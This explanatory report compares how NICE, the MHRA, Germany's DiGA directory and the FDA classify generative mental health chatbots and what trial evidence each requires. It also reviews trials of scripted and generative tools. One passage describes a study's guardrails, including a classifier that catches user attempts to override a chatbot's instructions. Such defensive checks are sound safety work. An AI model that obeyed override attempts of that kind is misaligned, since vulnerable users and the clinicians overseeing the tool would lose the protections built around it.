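# How much evidence to require before generative AI is used in mental health support

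## Scripted tools, generative tools and the terms of clinical evidence

A mental health chatbot is a program that converses in text with people about low mood, worry and other psychological difficulties. Many draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and test the thoughts that keep them anxious or depressed. Early chatbots showed users sentences that staff had written beforehand. Woebot, which dates from 2017 and is widely regarded as the first therapy chatbot, worked this way until its maker discontinued the app in 2025. Most newer products use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to compose sentences during the conversation. Some older products have changed too. Wysa was once wholly rule-based but now uses generative AI inside a fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative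 AI in Mental Health*.

The trials that support chatbots mostly tested scripted tools, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* points out, while the products on offer are increasingly generative. This makes the evidence awkward to use for anyone who has to approve or buy one.

### One message through each design

Suppose a user types "I failed again, I'm useless".

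A scripted tool first passes the message to a classifier, a program that engineers have trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Woebot's categories included relationships, sleep problems, money worries, and symptoms of anxiety or depression (Woebot Health, 2024). In the company's example, a user worries that coworkers dislike them, and the reply names stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, then ends with "Does that sound right?" The classifier might put the message about failing under low mood. Once the user confirms, the program displays the next line in the script's low-mood branch, perhaps an invitation to write down the thought "I'm useless" and look for evidence against it. A separate classifier scanned for signs of danger. When it found them, Woebot offered a list of helplines, and no member of staff read the message in real time.

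Reviewers can read every sentence a scripted tool can show. At Woebot Health, clinicians reviewed each line, and for clinical programmes the company also had to rate the lines for fidelity, meaning how closely the whole set resembles the established treatment. Reviewers can't know beforehand whether a new message will go to the right branch, so they can only estimate this by running labelled messages through the classifier and counting the mistakes. A scripted tool therefore typically fails by showing a sound sentence in the wrong place. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* describes repetition, stiff phrasing and generic comfort when people write something ambiguous or unusual.

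A scripted tool can also use a language model to interpret a user's message and match it to a reply written by people. Woebot Health favoured this arrangement and limited generated replies to studies overseen by an ethics board. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "AI-powered" whether people or a model wrote a product's replies.

A generative tool uses a language model to write its replies, so it needs no branches. The software sends the model the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far and the new message. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same message can get different replies at different times. One reply to "I failed again, I'm useless" might ask what happened.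 Another might offer revision tips for an exam the user never mentioned, or agree in a warm tone that the user has let people down. The reviewer can read the instructions and as many sample replies as time allows, but cannot read in advance the reply that a given patient will get.

Parks (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, writes that generative tools are more flexible than scripted ones but less predictable, and that long conversations can diverge in many more ways than single exchanges. Each reply affects what the user types next, so a test of isolated replies can miss what happens by the tenth turn. Open-endedness means that users can say anything, the product can answer in unlimited ways, and no test covers every exchange. Users of a scripted tool can also say anything, but its answers come from a finite list.

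Hybrid tools keep a fixed programme and let a model write some of the sentences inside it. Woebot Health built one for a study in 2023, and *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes its checks, which developers call guardrails, in unusual detail. One classifier looks for concerning language, which the team defined as clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to recent action. "I failed again, I'm useless" probably falls short of that definition and would pass. A message that met it would never reach the language model, and the user would be offered helplines instead. Another classifier catches gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the instructions, and the program steers the user back to the exercise. The remaining messages go to the model with a short set of rules against diagnosing,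 giving medical advice and using offensive language, even when repeating the user's own. The vendor's filter screens both the request and the answer for harmful content. Software then checks the reply's format and searches it for banned words before the user sees it.

Here the reviewer can read the programme, the rules and the banned words, and can measure how often each classifier errs, but still needs to sample the generated sentences. The study team read all 2,207 of them after the trial and found none that broke a rule. Yet when one user wrote only that they felt "hungover", the reply suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which the rules did not forbid.

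A generative tool's fidelity to a treatment also has to be estimated from a sample of its sessions. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o to deliver behavioural activation, a depression treatment that helps people return to rewarding activities. They ran sessions with artificial users and brought in clinical experts to find out how well it delivered the treatment.

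### The role the product plays

How much harm a bad sentence can do depends on what the user relies on the product for. The roles run roughly as follows.

- Information: the product explains what a panic attack is, or where to find a clinic.
- Wellbeing support: it helps people with stress or a bad day, and its maker claims no effect on any disorder.
- An aid between therapy sessions: a patient already in care practises skills with it. Some versions flag excerpts or write summaries for the therapist.
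- Treatment with a clinician: it delivers therapy for a diagnosed condition, and a clinician prescribes it or supervises its use.
- Treatment without a clinician: it delivers therapy on its own, possibly to people whom no professional has ever assessed.

A product can move from one role to another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave its advisers a hypothetical case in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). It starts with a language-model therapist that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression. The maker then wants to sell it without a prescription, then to have it diagnose and treat people who have seen no clinician, then to cover several conditions. Officially, the treatment roles remain hypothetical for generative tools in the United States. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026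 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

Wellbeing support is a contested category. Parks and five co-authors place "general mental health support" between tools held to no standard and medical devices. All six then worked for Unmind, which makes such a chatbot, so they had an interest in the category. They still argue that makers owe the public systematic evidence that even these tools are safe.

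Regulators start from intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for and for whom, although the FDA also considers a product's design and how it is distributed. Users may pay less attention to the label, and someone who types "I'm useless" into an app is unlikely to check whether it claims to treat depression. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) draw on research into everyday use of chatbots for emotional support and argue that such use complicates the notion of intended use. A reviewer would do well to record both the role the maker claims for the product and the role users are likely to give it.

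Greater autonomy also increases the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an FDA proposal to rank generative functions by autonomy, from supplying information to acting on their own, and to weigh that rank against the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) sort systems by capability, from exam knowledge, to single techniques within one session, to a complete course of therapy. But they warn that a system at the upper levels may follow a treatment faithfully and still not give patients its full benefit.

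### Scores and what they mean

Trials of chatbots commonly measure that benefit with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Both ask how often certain problems have bothered the person over the past two weeks, and score each answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The PHQ-9 has nine items, including one about suicidal thoughts, and is scored from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product in US sleep centers*. A change of 5 points is one suggested mark of clinical significance, cited in *Online-delivered 'Teaching Recovery Techniques' for young people with PTSD symptoms*. The GAD-7 has seven items and is scored from 0 to 21, with thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate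 and severe anxiety.

People can score high on a screening questionnaire without having the disorder it screens for. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, checked the GAD-7 questionnaire against interviews with 965 primary care patients. A score of 10 or more identified 89 per cent of those with generalised anxiety disorder, but only 29 per cent of the people who scored that high had the disorder. A trial that recruits by questionnaire alone can therefore enrol many people who do not have the condition the product claims to treat.

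### What a trial compares

People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a month later without it. A fall in symptom scores among a chatbot's users is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot helped. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to the product or to a comparison group, so that time, luck and motivation affect both groups alike and researchers can attribute any remaining difference to the product.

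What that difference means depends on what the control group receives. A waitlist control group receives nothing until the trial ends. Such trials account for the passage of time but not for attention, novelty or the hope of getting better. They almost always find that "something is better than nothing", as the psychologist Robert Levenson writes for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. An active control group receives another intervention, which may be real (a self-help book, a therapist, an older chatbot) or a sham. A sham chatbot might look the same and take the same amount of time but talk about neutral subjects. The FDA notes a high placebo response in behavioural health, and describes controls that match the product in everything except the therapeutic element. The natural control for isolating the effect of generated text is a scripted version of the same product, which Woebot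 Health chose for its 2023 study.

Researchers usually report the difference as an effect size: the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Take an invented trial in which both groups start at 14.4 on the GAD-7, the average among the diagnosed patients of Spitzer and colleagues. After eight weeks the chatbot group averages 9.6 and the waitlist group 12.0. With the standard deviation of 4.7 from those same patients, the effect size is

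(12.0 − 9.6) / 4.7 ≈ 0.51

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. The chatbot's users improved by 4.8 points, but half of that improvement would have happened without the chatbot. If the comparison group had used a self-help book and reached an average score of 10.5, the effect size would have been 0.9 / 4.7, or about 0.19, even with the same chatbot and the same patients. The effect size also depends on the standard deviation. If the trial had admitted only people with similar scores and the standard deviation had been 3.5, the original 2.4-point difference would have given an effect size of 0.69.

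A trial that finds no significant difference between two chatbots does not show that they are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Deciding whether one product can replace another therefore calls for a non-inferiority trial, which sets a margin in advance, say 2 points on the PHQ-9. The new product passes only if the confidence interval excludes any result worse than that margin. If users of the generative version end up 0.5 points worse off, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 better to 1.8 worse, it passes. With half as many participants, the interval would stretch to about 2.3 worse, and the same average result would fail. The margin also has to be smaller than the older product's benefit. If the scripted version beats no treatment by only 2 points, a successor that is 2 points worse may be no better than no treatment.

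Dropout can bias any of these comparisons. If 40 of 100 users stop answering because the chatbot did not help them, the average score of the other 60 overstates its benefit. A sound analysis keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups and tests how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing scores. Engagement is a poor substitute for outcome, partly because some studies measure it by logins and others by completed modules. Alison Darcy of Woebot Health, also writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, objects to counting minutes at all, because someone who recovers quickly would look like someone who gave up. Levenson similarly points out that people can be satisfied with a chatbot without getting better.

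Trials also record adverse events, meaning any harmful or unwelcome change in a participant's health during the study, whether or not the product caused it. Serious ones include death, a threat to life and admission to hospital. Investigators then judge which events the product probably caused. A trial that counts only medical events will miss unsafe replies that did no harm, for example because the user ignored them. An editor can delete an unsafe line from a scripted tool, but the reviewer of a generative tool needs an estimate of how often it produces unsafe replies. A trial of eighty people can easily miss a harm that affects one user in several hundred.

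How much of this evidence to require depends on what people would otherwise have. One patient told Parks and colleagues that the alternative to generative AI therapy was "to receive nothing". For a clinic that already runs a scripted programme, the alternative is that programme, and for someone in weekly therapy it may be a therapist. A reviewer therefore has to decide what a maker must show before generated text replaces scripted text, given the tool's role and the alternative.

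## Classifying the product and finding the evidence its tier requires

Regulators and health services have published documents that classify products by what the maker claims and specify the evidence expected for each class, but these documents serve different decisions. Device regulators in the United Kingdom and the United States control which products makers may sell as treatments. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which technologies are worth using, and a German agency decides which apps public insurers must pay for. A product can satisfy one of these bodies and fail another, so a reviewer who receives a certificate should first find out which of these decisions it relates to.

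### NICE's tiers and standards

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in August 2022, places software in one of three evidence tiers according to its intended purpose. Tier A covers systems that save money or staff time but have no measurable effect on individual patients, such as electronic prescribing. Tier B covers messaging services, mood diaries and general health information. Tier C covers software that informs or drives care, or that diagnoses or treats a condition, and NICE expects most regulated medical devices to fall into this tier.

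Whether a chatbot is tier B or tier C depends largely on personalisation. Sleep tips that are the same for every reader are tier B. Personalised guidance that uses behaviour change techniques is tier C, even if its only aim is a healthy lifestyle. A generative tool tailors nearly every reply to the person typing, so a maker who classifies a wellbeing chatbot as tier B has probably put it one tier too low.

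The framework contains 21 standards. Up to 17 apply to tier A and 20 to tier B. Tier C adds standard 14, evidence that the product works, and NICE varies what it asks for by function:

- Software that informs care can rely on real-world evaluations of its usefulness.
- Software that drives care, for example by aiding treatment or sorting patients by urgency, needs at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to UK care. The study may be observational.
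- Software that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality interventional study, in which researchers give people the product and measure what changes. NICE prefers a randomised controlled trial where that design is appropriate, but may accept a good comparative study from routine care.

A treatment should be compared with a care option that reflects what NHS patients get now, "such as a commonly used active intervention". A trial against a waitlist does not give NICE that comparison. The studies should also test the product itself. A maker who offers results from a similar product, such as trials of a scripted chatbot to support a generative one, has to explain why they apply. NICE tolerates less uncertainty when prompt and accurate treatment is vital to prevent death or serious deterioration.

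Other standards apply to every tier. The maker should show a successful pilot in UK services, define how much professional oversight the product needs, estimate its effect on the buyer's budget and agree a plan for tracking its use and performance. If a new function changes the product's purpose and its classification, the evaluation starts again. None of this is compulsory for buyers or replaces device regulation.

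NICE added requirements for artificial intelligence in the 2022 revision, mainly to cover adaptive algorithms, whose performance may change as they retrain. Makers should list their training and validation datasets, including their size, labelling and diversity, and describe what they did to limit bias between groups of users. They should also agree with the buyer how often the product will change, how they will detect falling performance, including for specific groups of people, and whom they will tell about it. For products sensitive to local conditions, NICE suggests a trial run in "silent mode", in which the software processes real local data but nobody acts on the results.

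These requirements suit a program that reads scans better than one that holds conversations. NICE published the revision three months before ChatGPT appeared. A company that builds on another firm's language model usually cannot list the training data. A silent run can test little more than a chatbot's individual replies, since users never see them and so never respond. Standard 7 expects experts to review a product's health information at set intervals, such as every year, but a generative tool has no finished text for them to review.

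### Early value assessments and the evidence behind them

Few new products can meet standard 14, which covers effectiveness. NICE therefore offers a reduced set of 16 standards for programmes that help makers gather evidence while patients use the product. The set leaves out standard 14, the UK pilot, both economic analyses and the check that the product can handle many users. NICE assumes that the maker has finished development and already holds any regulatory approval the product needs.

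NICE also runs its own early value assessments, in which a committee reviews the existing evidence for a group of products. The committee can recommend that services use a product while its maker collects more evidence, or it can restrict the product to research. If the evidence is mature, it can recommend the product for routine use through a full evaluation. A recommendation for early use comes with an evidence generation plan, which names the gaps and suggests studies to fill them. The benefit of a "NICE-recommended" product may therefore still be uncertain.

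*Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making*, a 2026 study by Hopkin, Coole and colleagues, examines how much evidence the committees had in all nine NICE evaluations of digital mental health technology published before September 2025. The evaluations covered 30 products for anxiety, depression, psychosis, insomnia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and tic disorders. The team extracted the design, participants and outcomes of 78 supporting studies, excluding those that reported only engagement, user experience or diagnostic accuracy. Five of the six authors work for NICE or the UK device regulator, so the study is largely an inside view, though most of the underlying documents are public.

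Of the 78 studies, 42 were randomised trials, 11 had a comparison group without randomisation and 20 had no comparison group. The design of the other five was not available. Twenty-one studies used an active control, 21 used standard care and 16 used a waitlist. The median study enrolled 180 people and analysed 129. In seven studies, more than half of the participants had dropped out by the main measurement.

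Sixty studies met their primary endpoint, the main outcome by which a trial is judged, and nine missed it. That success rate probably overstates how well the products work. Only 37 studies had a registration or a published protocol, and when a study did not state its primary endpoint, Hopkin and colleagues inferred it from how prominently the report presented each outcome, which is likely to favour positive results. Only 34 studies reported how they dealt with adverse events. This is the most worrying figure in the paper for a product that talks to people in distress, because a study cannot support a claim of safety if its researchers did not look for harm.

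The evidence for individual products was patchier. Five products had no relevant study, and NICE restricted all five to research. Twelve had one study, and the best-supported product had 21. Eight had at least one study that combined randomisation, some form of blinding, a primary endpoint that was defined and met, a measure of quality of life or functioning, reporting of adverse events, basic demographic information and UK results. Across the evaluations, the committees made two recommendations for routine use, 20 for use while evidence accumulates and 20 for research only.

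The typical app on sale probably has weaker evidence behind it than the products in this sample, because NICE chooses topics partly by how much evidence is available. The study also provides little evidence about generated text, because the evaluations of therapies for adult depression and anxiety date from May 2023 and the team did not record how each product produced its words. Its most useful result for a buyer may be the list of gaps in the seven evidence generation plans. Six plans listed a need for data on costs and use of services, five for a comparison with relevant alternatives, and four for data on adverse events.

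### When UK rules make a chatbot a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under its guidance, *Digital Mental Health Technology* (version 1.3, July 2026), a product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its software does enough with the information it receives.

A medical purpose combines a clinical task, such as monitoring or treating, with a condition or symptom at a level a clinician would consider relevant. The MHRA lists "AI therapist" as an example of treatment. An app for poor sleep has no medical purpose if it is only for people below the clinical level, but it gains one if the maker says it also suits people with insomnia disorder or that better sleep can prevent depression. An app that reduces stress "for those with epilepsy" also has a medical purpose, because it is for people with a diagnosed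 condition.

A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device, because the MHRA also looks at advertising, social media and how people actually use the product. One sign of a medical purpose is that an app includes a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and lets people keep using the app whatever they score. Another is that an NHS service uses or recommends the app. In one example from the guidance, primary care staff regularly recommend a "wellbeing" product to patients with moderate depression. Its maker must either have it regulated as a device or remove the medical suggestions and make sure that clinicians stop recommending it. A clinic may therefore turn a wellbeing companion into a medical device by buying it for depressed patients.

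The second question is whether the product has low or high functionality. Storing information, passing it on unchanged, or showing fixed content that the user selects like a chapter in a book counts as low functionality. So does a calculation that typical users can check themselves, though the MHRA expects user studies to prove they can. Interactive or personalised output counts as high functionality, as does any processing with AI. In the MHRA's example of a sign-in page, a fixed form that asks for a few personal details has low functionality, while a generative chatbot that collects similar details in a welcoming tone has high functionality. An "AI coach / companion / therapist" also has high functionality.

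As a result, whether a product is a device can depend on how it produces its text. Ten fixed modules about depression, with worksheets, have a medical purpose but low functionality, so they fall outside the rules. If the maker adds a generative guide to the same modules, that function is a device. Being scripted would not exempt most chatbots, because a program that chooses replies based on what the user types is already interactive.

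Devices then fall into risk classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A maker can certify a Class I device itself and register it with the MHRA, but an independent body must approve devices in Class IIa and above. Great Britain's rules date from an older European directive, and those for therapeutic devices mostly concern energy delivered to the body. Software that provides a direct diagnosis is Class IIa, and devices that no other rule covers are Class I. On a plain reading, a chatbot that treats depression without diagnosing it is therefore Class I and needs no outside review before sale. For lay users, even an "indicative diagnosis" may count as direct diagnosis, so a maker whose chatbot tells users they seem to have depression would find it hard to justify Class I.

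Northern Ireland follows the newer European regulation, under which the MHRA expects almost all mental health software that counts as a device to be at least Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could lead to serious deterioration, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so a device sold through them has to meet the rules for both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The class also differs from what a buyer might expect from NICE's "potential mapping", which puts software that treats even a non-serious condition in Class IIa. Buyers may want to ask the maker which rules the certificate was issued under.

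The MHRA guidance determines whether a product is a medical device and, if so, its class. It says that the product's purpose and functionality determine what kind of clinical evidence the maker needs, but it does not specify a trial. The agency is still working on this. The second phase of its project began in May 2026 and runs until autumn 2028, according to MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* page.

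### Germany's directory of reimbursable apps

Under Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of 2019, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe certain apps, and the statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices lists these apps in the DiGA directory, named after the German for "digital health applications", and decides on each request for listing within three months. An app must already be a certified medical device in Class I, IIa or, since 2024, IIb. Apps that only help healthy people stay well are not eligible.

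For permanent listing, the maker has to show a "positive healthcare effect" in a study that compares people who use the app with people who do not. The app can either provide a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms or a better quality of life, or help patients manage their illness and find their way through care. The comparison group may receive usual treatment, another listed app or, where that reflects real conditions, no treatment. The study can be retrospective, though makers have mostly run randomised trials. It should take place in Germany unless the maker can show that results from elsewhere apply to German care. For a Class IIb app, only a medical benefit counts, and the study must be prospective.

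A maker without such a study can apply for a 12-month provisional listing, which the institute can extend by up to 12 more months. The app must meet the same requirements for safety, data protection and quality. Instead of proof of benefit, the maker submits an analysis of existing data, usually from the literature and a pilot, showing that the benefit is plausible. The maker also submits a plan from an independent scientific institution for the study that will test it. Insurers pay for the app during the provisional listing, but it leaves the directory if the study fails.

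Germany requires a comparison for permanent listing but is less strict than NICE about what the app is compared with. A trial against a waitlist can be enough for a German listing, but an English buyer could not learn from it whether the app is better than the self-help programme already on offer.

### The American device class for behavioural therapy software

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as treating or preventing disease. The FDA sorts devices into Classes I to III and adds controls as the risk rises. Class II devices usually must meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. The maker of a moderate-risk product can show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the 510(k) route). If nothing comparable exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new device type (the De Novo route). High-risk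 devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

The class closest to a therapy chatbot is the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders", at section 882.5801 of the federal device regulations. It covers prescription software that delivers therapy for a specific condition as an adjunct to outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The special controls require clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate that model as the device implements it. The maker must also document and test the software, and the label must warn that the device is not a stand-alone therapy.

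The second half of the data requirement is harder for a generative tool to meet. For the first half, a maker can cite decades of trials supporting CBT for depression, but those trials do not show that a language model delivers CBT or that patients benefit from using one. The regulation does not require a randomised trial, though the FDA reports that makers typically run one. The agency expects a prospective, well-controlled design with outcomes chosen in advance, a safety monitoring plan and a statistical analysis plan. The length of the study should suit the course of the disorder.

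This class covers only adjuncts, so a chatbot that treats people without a clinician falls outside it. Its maker would probably need the De Novo route or premarket approval. Selling a prescription product cleared through 510(k) directly to consumers would likely need a new submission too. Even a supervised generative tool might not be cleared on the basis of an older scripted one. An FDA official told the agency's advisers that "additional approaches and special controls may be needed for" generative products, as Law360 reported. No precedent settles the question, because although the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices and fewer than 20 digital mental health devices by November 2025, no device was in both groups.

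Some low-risk software meets the definition of a device but falls under enforcement discretion, so the FDA does not currently intend to enforce the device requirements. One example is software that helps patients with a psychiatric diagnosis keep up their coping skills by offering a "skill of the day" they can open when they feel more anxious. A fixed library of such skills fits this example well, but the example does not clearly cover a chatbot that composes a personal exercise from a patient's description of a bad day. Products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle are not devices. The agency's TEMPO pilot lets some makers of digital devices collect real-world data before authorisation.

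### The FDA's two-axis grid

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of August 2026, proposes ranking generative functions on two axes, autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output. On its web page about the paper, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future applications, and leaves open whether the ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers.

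*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides the autonomy axis into four levels: giving information without direction, directing the user towards an action, taking action under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe, and risk rises along both axes.

The autonomy axis is harder to apply to conversation than it looks. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. A reply becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Telling the user who typed "I failed again, I'm useless" that setbacks often bring on harsh thoughts is information, while replying "Leave the revision tonight and ring your sister" is direction. Adding "talk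 to your doctor" may not make the second reply less directive. A chatbot can move from information to direction within a few turns, and the FDA asks how the grid should deal with such conversations.

The agency also asks about functions that decide when a user needs more help. Too little escalation delays care, while too much causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and users may stop trusting the warnings. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency's paper treats functions for patients as potentially riskier than those for professionals, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. For example, "you have let everyone down" may sound right to a person in a depressive episode.

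Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard method for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison holds only in part, because the grid accounts for autonomy, which affects the chance that a mistake reaches the patient uncorrected, but not for how often the model makes mistakes. Two chatbots with the same function occupy the same cell even if one gives an unsafe reply in one in every hundred conversations and the other in one in every hundred thousand. The error rate has to be measured by testing, though the grid can indicate how rigorous that testing should be.

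The grid also does not yet specify what evidence each cell requires. Covington notes that the FDA does not state how much scrutiny each region would bring, how the regions relate to Classes I to III, or which generative functions count as devices. The agency says that the evidence required could increase with risk, and it outlines tests of competence followed by confirmation in clinical use, without requiring a prospective trial in every case. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments on the FDA's paper. Formal guidance may take years. Covington notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years after that.

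### One chatbot under three claims

The table below classifies a chatbot for adults that uses another company's language model to write every reply. Only the maker's claim about the product changes from column to column. The classifications are interpretations of the rules, and no authority has ruled on this product.

| Framework | "A companion for stressful days" | "Helps patients in treatment for depression practise skills between sessions" | "Treats depression in adults, no therapist needed" |
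|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Tier C (informs care), because its guidance is personal. Real-world evaluation of usefulness. | Tier C (drives care). At least one high-quality study, which may be observational. | Tier C (treats a condition). At least one high-quality interventional study, preferably randomised, against current NHS care. |
| MHRA | Not a device while its purpose, marketing and use stay below the clinical level. | Device. Probably Class I in Great Britain, at least IIa in Northern Ireland. | Device. Class I in Great Britain unless it also diagnoses. At least IIa in Northern Ireland, with a case for IIb or III. |
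| DiGA directory | Not eligible. | Eligible once certified. Comparative study for permanent listing, and better self-management may count. Pilot data and a study plan for provisional listing. | Eligible once certified, but only for patients with a diagnosis. Same evidence in Class IIa. In IIb, a prospective comparative study of medical benefit. |
| FDA behavioural therapy class | Outside the class. | Inside if a clinician prescribes and supervises it. Clinical data on the therapy as the software delivers it. | Outside the class, which covers adjuncts only. De Novo or premarket approval, with clinical evidence. |
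| FDA discussion paper | Lower part of the grid, if it is a device at all, but it rises as replies become directive. | Directs action. The therapist may catch some errors. | Directs action or acts autonomously, with severe consequences. No set evidence for any cell. |

The middle column is the least stable because a product's classification can depend on how its maker describes it. Under NICE's rules, a product cannot be in "drives care" if its maker describes it as a treatment for a diagnosed condition. Changing "practise skills" to "delivers CBT between sessions" may therefore move a chatbot into the treatment group, where it would need an interventional study, even though its conversations might be identical. A reviewer can guard against this by reading transcripts and asking whether a clinician would call the conversations therapy.

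In Great Britain, the two columns on the right can lead to the same device class, so the maker of an unsupervised depression treatment might hold a valid Class I registration without a trial that NICE would accept. The registration permits sale, but a buyer who treats it as proof of benefit has not applied standard 14.

The treatment claim also makes a therapy chatbot hard to place on the FDA's autonomy axis. Applied Clinical Trials gives the initiation of a clinical order as an example of autonomous action. A chatbot that delivers a whole course of psychotherapy unsupervised is arguably as autonomous as a device can be, because its sentences are the treatment. It could also be read as directing action at most, since it produces only sentences and orders nothing. Classifying it as autonomous seems safer for a product used by people who may be suicidal.

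### Which frameworks deal with generated text

Of the rules now in force, only the UK device guidance mentions generative chatbots. It covers whether they count as devices, but not how a maker can show that their replies are safe. NICE's additions on AI cover training data, bias and changes in performance, all of which matter for a language model, but NICE wrote them for software whose outputs can be checked against a right answer. The American behavioural therapy class and the DiGA directory require evidence of a product's effect on patients and have no separate test for how it generates text. A generative tool therefore cannot avoid the requirement for clinical data by being new, but a trial with good average results could satisfy either set of requirements without anyone having estimated how often the chatbot says something dangerous.

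Of the five frameworks, the FDA's discussion paper addresses generated text most directly. It covers variable answers to similar prompts, conversations that change character, and updates to a model that the device maker does not control. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering an evaluation inspired by how clinicians are assessed and credentialed. It would evaluate the finished product, including its instructions and guardrails, so the language model's exam scores would not be enough on their own. But the paper is not binding, and none of the five frameworks specifies how many conversations a maker should test or what rate of unsafe replies is too high.

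## Reading the trials of scripted and generative chatbots

A product's tier or device class determines how much evidence its maker should have, but a reviewer also needs to know how much exists. Researchers have run controlled trials of scripted tools for almost a decade. Trials of tools built on modern language models are fewer and more recent.

### Scripted tools and their pooled results

In 2017 Woebot's developers published a trial that randomly assigned 70 students to the chatbot or to written information about depression. After two weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen more among the Woebot users. Tong, Wong and colleagues report the effect size as 0.44 in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (2025). The students knew which one they had been given, and Alison Darcy of Woebot Health was one of the trial's three authors.

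An early study of Wysa produced a similar figure, 0.47, from a much weaker design. The researchers compared heavy users of the app with light users, without assigning people to either group. People who were already recovering may have had more energy to use the app, so their recovery could explain their heavier use rather than the reverse.

Tong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of fully scripted chatbots. Psychologists and wellbeing staff wrote ten short chatbots in Cantonese on topics such as stress, anger and loneliness, and users replied by choosing from fixed options. The team assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to either one chatbot a day for ten days or a waitlist. Right after the ten days, the chatbot group did slightly better on depressive symptoms, with an effect size of 0.26. The groups no longer differed significantly at the follow-up, which the abstract places at one month and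 the methods section at day 21. Because the participants came from the general public, many probably had few symptoms to reduce.

A meta-analysis pools trials like these and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* separates scripted tools from generative ones. For scripted tools, the pooled effect size is 0.27 for depression, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51, and 0.15 for anxiety, with an interval that includes zero. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.27 is a difference of about 1.4 points on a 27-point scale.

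Zhong and colleagues came to nearly the same figures in 2024, 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, from 18 trials that they did not separate by type of chatbot. They found no lasting effect at three months, but that finding rests on little evidence. Only two of the 18 trials followed people for that long, according to the trial lengths listed in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews.

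*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials of chatbots that deliver CBT and found larger effects of 0.55 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. It included only trials of adults who already had at least mild symptoms, which may explain part of the difference, since people without symptoms cannot improve much. At the longest follow-up in each trial, the effect on depression was 0.32 and that on anxiety was no longer significant. So some benefit for depression may well outlast the treatment. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low.

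Effects also depend on what the control group does. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, reports an effect of 0.41 on depression in three comparisons with inactive or low-intensity controls. In two other comparisons, the control group also had a program to talk to, and the pooled difference was 0.17 in the control group's favour, with an interval wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a large disadvantage for the chatbot being tested. Two comparisons are too few to settle the question, but we would expect this pattern if part of the benefit comes simply from having something to talk to.

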